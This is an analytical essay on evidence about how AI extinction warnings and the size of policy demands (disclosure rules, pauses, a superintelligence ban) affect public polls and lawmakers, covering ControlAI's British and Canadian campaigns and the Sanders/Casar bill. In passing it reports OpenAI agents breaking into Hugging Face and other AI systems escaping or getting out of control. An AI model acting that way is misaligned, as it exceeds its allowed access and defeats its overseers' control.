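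The biggest shifts in belief occurred in an audience that chose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the danger and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The median estimate after the event was 70 per cent. That figure covers severe loss of human power as well as extinction, and assumes that nothing impedes AI development.

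The survey had no comparison group, and one of the book's two authors helped run it. Still, the book asks for a worldwide ban, and that did not put the newcomers off its warning. This is mild evidence against the worry about sounding extreme, at least for people willing to spend an evening hearing the whole argument.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Participants saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth. The paper attributes extinction's low ranking to people avoiding thoughts of their own death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling to care about dangers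 unlike anything in their own lives.

The method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade. It also can't show whether people who respond to a message about jobs will support measures against superintelligence, and ControlAI doubts that they will. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for a group that campaigns on AI, believe that pressure over everyday concerns can lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. Their test doesn't settle this, because respondents chose between warnings, not laws.

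They mention that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is an awkward case for their theory, because it changed public opinion although it dealt with mass death. They explain this by saying that millions of viewers remembered the Second World War and every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If that is right, the Hugging Face break-in may have given people a little of the experience they lacked in October 2025, which fits what Engagious saw in August 2026.

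One informal experiment suggests that a warning can also make an ambitious policy seem more achievable. In *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, some participants read a scenario in which advisers unanimously recommended a military strike to stop a threat from AI, and 38 per cent of these participants authorised the strike. Those who had read the scenario put the chance that the United States and China would ever jointly pause AI development at 19 per cent, against 13 per cent for those who had not. The combined result for the questions on cooperation was only just statistically significant. If it held up, it would matter to advocates who stay quiet about a treaty because they think nobody can imagine one.

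### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments paired an extinction claim with asks of different sizes and measured whether people thought the speaker was sincere. Hoes and Gilardi varied the warning but included no ask. The nudge experiments varied the remedy but had no warning or speaker. Simpson and colleagues varied a group's demands but did not measure whether people thought its members were sincere. So the evidence for both complaints about extinction claims is indirect.

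Two registered trials will come closer to testing how a proposed remedy changes belief in a warning, but neither will test it. Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, plan to give people one of six short pieces of information about AI and measure, among other things, their support for national and global governance of it. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, plan to study how Americans' beliefs about society's long-term future, including the effects of climate change, relate to the policies they support. That trial is due to end in January 2027.

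The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Participants would read one of six versions of a short speech, in which the speaker warns either of extinction or of ordinary harms such as job losses, and then asks for a disclosure rule, a licence or a treaty. They would then say whether they think the speaker believes the warning, how likely they think the danger is and whether they support the proposed policy. In a further version, the speaker could ask for disclosure and add that he would prefer a treaty, which would test Christiano's approach directly. Varying whether the speaker runs an AI company would also be useful.

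To detect an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, the experiment would need about 800 people for each version, or 4,800 for the basic six, the same number as in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment. It would need roughly twice as many to test whether the size of the ask matters more after a warning of extinction than after an ordinary one.

If modest policy asks make extinction warnings seem insincere, listeners who hear such a warning should rate the speaker as more sincere when he asks for a treaty than when he asks for a disclosure rule. If asking for a treaty makes him sound extreme, they should also think extinction less likely when he asks for one. Both could happen at once if listeners decide that the speaker is honest but wrong. Advocates would then have to choose between seeming sincere and convincing people of the risk.

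## Surveys and campaign results on how large demands are received

Nobody has run that experiment, but pollsters asked Americans about AI rules many times in September 2026, and campaigners have spent two years asking lawmakers for measures of different sizes. The polls help show whether support falls as the ask grows, and whether people must believe the extinction claim before they will support a large ask. They don't measure whether anyone finds the person asking sincere.

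### Support by size of ask

None of these polls asked the same people about every measure from disclosure to a treaty, so the table compares answers to different questions. The oldest figure comes from Marcus's May 2025 essay *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*. The others come from *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times), *Poll* (The Blaze, 2026) and *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams).

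| Pollster or sponsor | Sample | What people considered | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, by May 2025 | Voters | A federal agency to regulate AI | 82% | Not given |
| AP-NORC, Sep 2026 | US adults | Whether it is "extremely" or "very" important for government to keep AI under human control | About 80% | Not given |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 Sep 2026 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% | 13% |
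| POLITICO/Public First, 13–15 Sep 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pausing AI development to reduce risks, or continuing | 48% | 31% |
| Data for Progress, Sep 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pausing advanced AI for a time and banning superintelligence for good | 68% | 25% |

As the ask grows, support drops from 82 per cent for an agency to 48 per cent for a pause, then rises to 68 per cent for a pause and a ban together. This is partly because the share of undecided respondents ranged from 32 per cent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll to 7 per cent in the Data for Progress poll. Among people who took a side, 81 per cent favoured a slowdown, 73 per cent the pause and ban, and 61 per cent the pause alone.

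A poll's sponsor can also affect its results. The highest figures for any specific policy came from the AI Policy Institute, which wants more regulation, and Data for Progress, a progressive think tank. Polls for news organisations found less support for milder measures. Pollsters who want a policy to look popular can describe it attractively without lying.

The remaining difference probably comes from what people thought they would be giving up. Public First asked about AI development in general, which includes the chatbots people already use. Data for Progress asked about advanced systems and about machines that nobody has built. YouGov offered 2,051 adults a similar choice for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and most wanted AI development to slow down, while very few wanted it to stop completely. Voters don't expect to miss superintelligence, so a ban on it can be more popular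 than a pause on all AI, even though the ban ranks higher on the five-step scale.

The 68 per cent approved a summary of the bill, and some of them might object to what its definitions would ban. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The bill would also ban systems with what it calls precursor characteristics. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to deceive humans, which some current models arguably have.

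Casar also simplified the result in a radio interview, KMUW's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), saying about 70 per cent of Americans supported "an immediate ban on artificial superintelligence". As Common Dreams reported it, the question combined the ban with a temporary pause, and the poll surveyed likely voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a later survey in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Voters who oppose this do not necessarily support prison sentences for the companies' engineers.

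As reported, none of these questions mentioned what people would lose under the policy. In the nudge experiments, a carbon tax was much less popular when the researchers reminded people that it would raise living costs. Support for an AI ban could fall similarly once opponents began to advertise against it. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI "safely and responsibly" and staying ahead of other countries, 73 per cent chose safety and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. However, it is easy to approve of responsible development when the question doesn't mention anything you would lose.

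### Support without belief in extinction

Public First also asked people how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent thought it almost certainly would, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. Since 48 per cent wanted a pause and only 37 per cent saw a significant or near-certain risk, at least 11 per cent of the sample wanted a pause without thinking the risk was that large. And since 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, at least 15 per cent saw one but didn't choose a pause.

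These are minimum figures, and the real overlap could be much smaller. The answers are also hard to take quite literally. If one adult in six really thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, more of them would presumably be talking about it. People answer polls in seconds and with no consequences for themselves, so some of the 17 per cent may only have meant that they dislike where AI is going.

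Many Republicans seem to support a ban on superintelligence without being very frightened of AI. In the same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. But 63 per cent of Republicans supported the pause and ban in the Data for Progress poll, against 72 per cent of Democrats. One poll sampled adults and the other likely voters, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap between 29 and 63 per cent.

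The most dramatic warnings also came too late to explain the 68 per cent. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the day before Data for Progress published its result, and said that many colleagues privately feared AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Most or all respondents must therefore have answered before he spoke, though after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

People can support large demands because of risks short of extinction. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, called for a pause on AI models and data centres because he considered even a 5 per cent chance of a bioweapon, entrenched dictatorship or a ruined economy too high. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. The AP-NORC poll found that protecting workers mattered to Americans about as much as keeping AI under human control.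 One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his chief worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, before mentioning *Terminator*. For many voters, then, risks other than extinction can justify a ban, though these voters might accept a weaker substitute that protected jobs.

### A frank warning and a middle-sized ask in Britain

Lawmakers risk more than poll respondents because they have to put their names to an ask. ControlAI began approaching British lawmakers in December 2024 with no contacts among them. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures. According to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, about three of ControlAI's 9 to 15 staff worked on it directly, and they held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already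 supported the cause signed after a meeting.

The two authors declare a conflict of interest. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on the draft, and the post ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. The number of signatures is easy to check, but the 48.5 per cent figure is based on ControlAI's own records.

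That rate also applies only to lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, and those who thought the subject ridiculous would probably have declined. If all 160 meetings were with uncommitted lawmakers, about 78 signatures came from them, and nearly 50 people signed some other way, such as by email. The signatories make up about 9 per cent of British parliamentarians.

The statement mentions extinction only as a risk that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have warned about, and the signatories do not say that they agree. It asks for binding regulation that the government had already promised, so a member of the governing party could sign it as a reminder of existing policy. The campaign therefore tested a frank warning in private meetings combined with a middle-sized ask, rather than a call for a treaty.

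Within those limits, the result counts against the worry that the word "extinction" would sound extreme and end the conversation with lawmakers. ControlAI's staff told politicians directly that AI could kill everyone, and about half of those they met then signed on to the campaign.

### The eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and placed it at or near the top for speed. The eight were well known and fairly successful, which makes them a demanding standard. But the total for ControlAI includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while several of the others counted only members of the House of Commons. Its Westminster supporters divide almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 of them are MPs. Four of the eight can be compared on MPs alone, with the monthly rates worked out from the post's figures.

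| Campaign and year of launch | What it asked MPs to do | MPs who agreed | Time | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, 2005 | Sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | Back a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| ControlAI, 2024 | Sign the statement on AI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | Back a Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
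| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | Accept broad environmental principles | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 0.7 |

On this measure ControlAI recruited at the same speed as Zero Hour, and much more slowly than the campaign that led to a climate law and the one that helped bring about a referendum. The other four campaigns are harder to compare. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group collected about 50 names on open letters in three years, and Results UK counts 375 members of parliamentary groups over forty years. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters.

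ControlAI had a much harder start than the Big Ask or the People's Pledge. The Big Ask had about 200,000 letter-writers and a coalition of more than a hundred organisations. Before the People's Pledge began, a poll had found 61 per cent of the public in favour of a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days of the pledge's launch. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. With three advisers and an unfamiliar subject, ControlAI did well to match Zero Hour, which started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency.

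Recruitment may have slowed. ControlAI (2026) reported more than 110 British supporters by the end of January, so it gained at most about five a month over the next three months, compared with roughly eight a month before that. Its staff may have been busy elsewhere, or the most willing lawmakers may already have signed.

Signatures have also led to modest proposals so far. In March 2026, Alex Sobel, one of the supporters, proposed an amendment, which ControlAI had helped draft, to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and require a report on the causes of such emergencies, which would have to consider superintelligence. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. This is much less than a prohibition, and the Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. ControlAI has also drafted its own bill and is still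 inviting MPs to introduce it.

Most of the signatories are backbenchers, who don't decide government policy. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies over roughly the same period, compared with about one for ControlAI. If ministers continue to do nothing, it will be hard to tell whether they found the request too large or heard more from the companies.

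### A prohibition in Canada

ControlAI asks for more in Canada, where it has briefed over 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months on the danger of extinction and the need for an international coalition to prevent superintelligence. Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher on its staff, leads the work and briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026 alone. The campaigners have appeared before two committees of each house.

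About 13 Canadian lawmakers a month took a briefing, compared with about 10 meetings a month in Britain, where ControlAI had three times as many people. So raising a prohibition doesn't seem to stop lawmakers from agreeing to meet, although they often accept meetings on subjects they know little about.

ControlAI advertises its number of supporters in Britain, but in Canada it advertises briefings and committee appearances. This may be because the Canadian campaign for a prohibition is newer and has few supporters to count yet, or because lawmakers are more reluctant to sign up to a ban than to binding regulation. A Canadian figure comparable to the 48.5 per cent would be the best available evidence on whether lawmakers who hear the same warning are less likely to support a larger demand. ControlAI could collect it by recording who signs.

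### Private praise for a blunt book

Soares cited the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as evidence that people are ready for a blunt warning. Before publication, he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares also lists people he reached through weak personal connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the writer Stephen Fry, and nearly all of them thought the subject was important. A friend who had helped draft SB 1047, and thought it failed because it was too controversial, said the endorsements were slightly undermining his view of what Washington would accept.

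Five out of seven is a small sample, compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 30 to 95 per cent. Soares reports that he wrote to many famous people he didn't know and few answered, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Authors tend to approach readers they expect to be sympathetic. A retired officer can also recommend a book on its cover without supporting an inspection regime for computer chips.

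Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but in the summer of 2025 none would do so publicly. This doesn't fit easily with Soares's advice, because if frankness is well received, the members who welcomed it in private should have had little to fear from repeating it. Their silence suggests they expected to look extreme, and they may judge that risk better than an author can, since their job is to win elections. They may also have praised the book out of politeness, without agreeing with it much.

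A few members of Congress were already speaking openly about the danger. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a June 2025 hearing where Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention. They were commenting on testimony about competition with China, which gave them a respectable setting for the subject. Endorsing a book that calls for a worldwide ban would have tied them to that demand as well as the warning. That may be why some lawmakers stayed quiet about the book while others signed ControlAI's statement, though the two groups also sat in different countries with different party systems.

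### Lawmakers who asked for a ban

By the autumn of 2026 some members of Congress were asking for a ban themselves. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September and published it on the 23rd. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would stop anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning models above 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements on a ban.

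The sponsors answered the worry about sounding extreme in different ways. Casar said the bill "isn't bold" and called it common sense. Sanders accepted the label, telling reporters he would rather be called an alarmist than be a father or grandfather "asleep at the wheel", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. They also had support from inside the companies. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the present course will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". His ask is as large as his warning, so nobody can call him insincere for asking too little.

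The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped to introduce the bill, wrote that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day 1". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes some of the replies, including one from a man who said he was dying of lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because medical research with AI might save his life. Bostrom makes the same argument with averages and life expectancies, but it is harder to answer when it comes from a patient talking about his own life.

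Later that month Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems, and Ansari wrote that action "can't wait until 2027". Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, agreed with most of Wang's warning but pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to intervene. Common Dreams quotes him calling Wang's proposal "milquetoast". Fithian wanted an immediate halt to training new frontier models and a deal with China.

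### Lawmakers and allies who refused

Not all of the bill's critics dismissed the danger. Trump called the warnings a hoax and told the United Nations that he would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, ridiculed the idea that China would hold back if America did. His objection doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is dangerous, and a treaty that China signed would answer it.

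The refusals most relevant to the worry about sounding extreme came from people who share some of the fear. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had called earlier that month for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end the AI race. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but would not endorse the ban, saying that "a more measured approach is necessary". Representative Ro Khanna also wanted an agreement with China, but on "basic inspections and safety standards".

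Most Democrats with power over the agenda are asking for less. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper's priorities include thorough outside evaluation of AI systems, the audit step on the scale. Senate leader Chuck Schumer promises comprehensive legislation that would also keep America "at the forefront of innovation". Gândul's *Democrații iau în considerare să limiteze dezvoltarea accelerată a superinteligenței* reports that Lieu, the only sitting legislator to have signed an extinction statement before ControlAI began, now promises public hearings and laws with reasonable guardrails.

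Lieu's modest ask need not mean that his signature was insincere, because he was speaking about what the next House would pass. A bill has to attract colleagues who did not sign, and if the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Even among people who had warned of extinction or called for a treaty, then, the size of an ask seems to depend heavily on the person's job.

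The 68 per cent support in the polls has not led to votes. The House and Senate versions of the ban both went to committee, and neither had become law by late November. Politicians know that voters who tell a pollster they support a ban may not care enough to choose a candidate because of it.

### How much events explain

Soares attributed the change in Washington to speaking frankly, while the commenter on his essay attributed it to better AI. The events of 2026 support the commenter more than Soares. Yudkowsky had asked for a worldwide ban in 2023, and the Statement on Superintelligence had asked for a prohibition in October 2025. The request had hardly changed when Sanders and Casar took it up, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing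 to incidents in which systems built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got out of control.

Ted Cruz is a similar example from the other party. In 2025 Soares quoted him as someone the case for regulation had not reached. In November 2026 Cruz said he hoped Republicans and Democrats would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". A bolder bill or a franker book is unlikely to have changed his mind, because he was answering questions about a proposed Senate committee after a summer of break-ins.

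The insiders' warnings in September seem to have had little effect on public opinion, at least on one measure. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, a change small enough to be chance. Meanwhile, the share of Americans very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41 to 53 per cent in a year, and voters who rejected data centres in November often objected to electricity bills and noise. Some of the support for a ban on superintelligence may come from people who are simply fed up with AI companies.

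Britain is the main exception. The break-in can't have caused any of the 125 signatures there, because they all came before it. Better AI systems may still have helped, since lawmakers were using chatbots that kept improving. No other campaign approached the same lawmakers with a different request, so there is nothing to compare the result with. But lawmakers signed after a single conversation, often without having heard of superintelligence before, and that is better evidence that frank briefings work than anything that happened in Congress after July.

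Events also can't explain why people made demands of different sizes. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions ten House members from both parties who cited escaped AI agents that same September and asked their leaders only to speed up oversight bills already under way. Sanders had the same incidents in mind and asked for a permanent ban. Before the break-in, he had already called for a halt to new data centres and for public ownership of half of the country's AI companies, so he was likely to choose the largest measure available.
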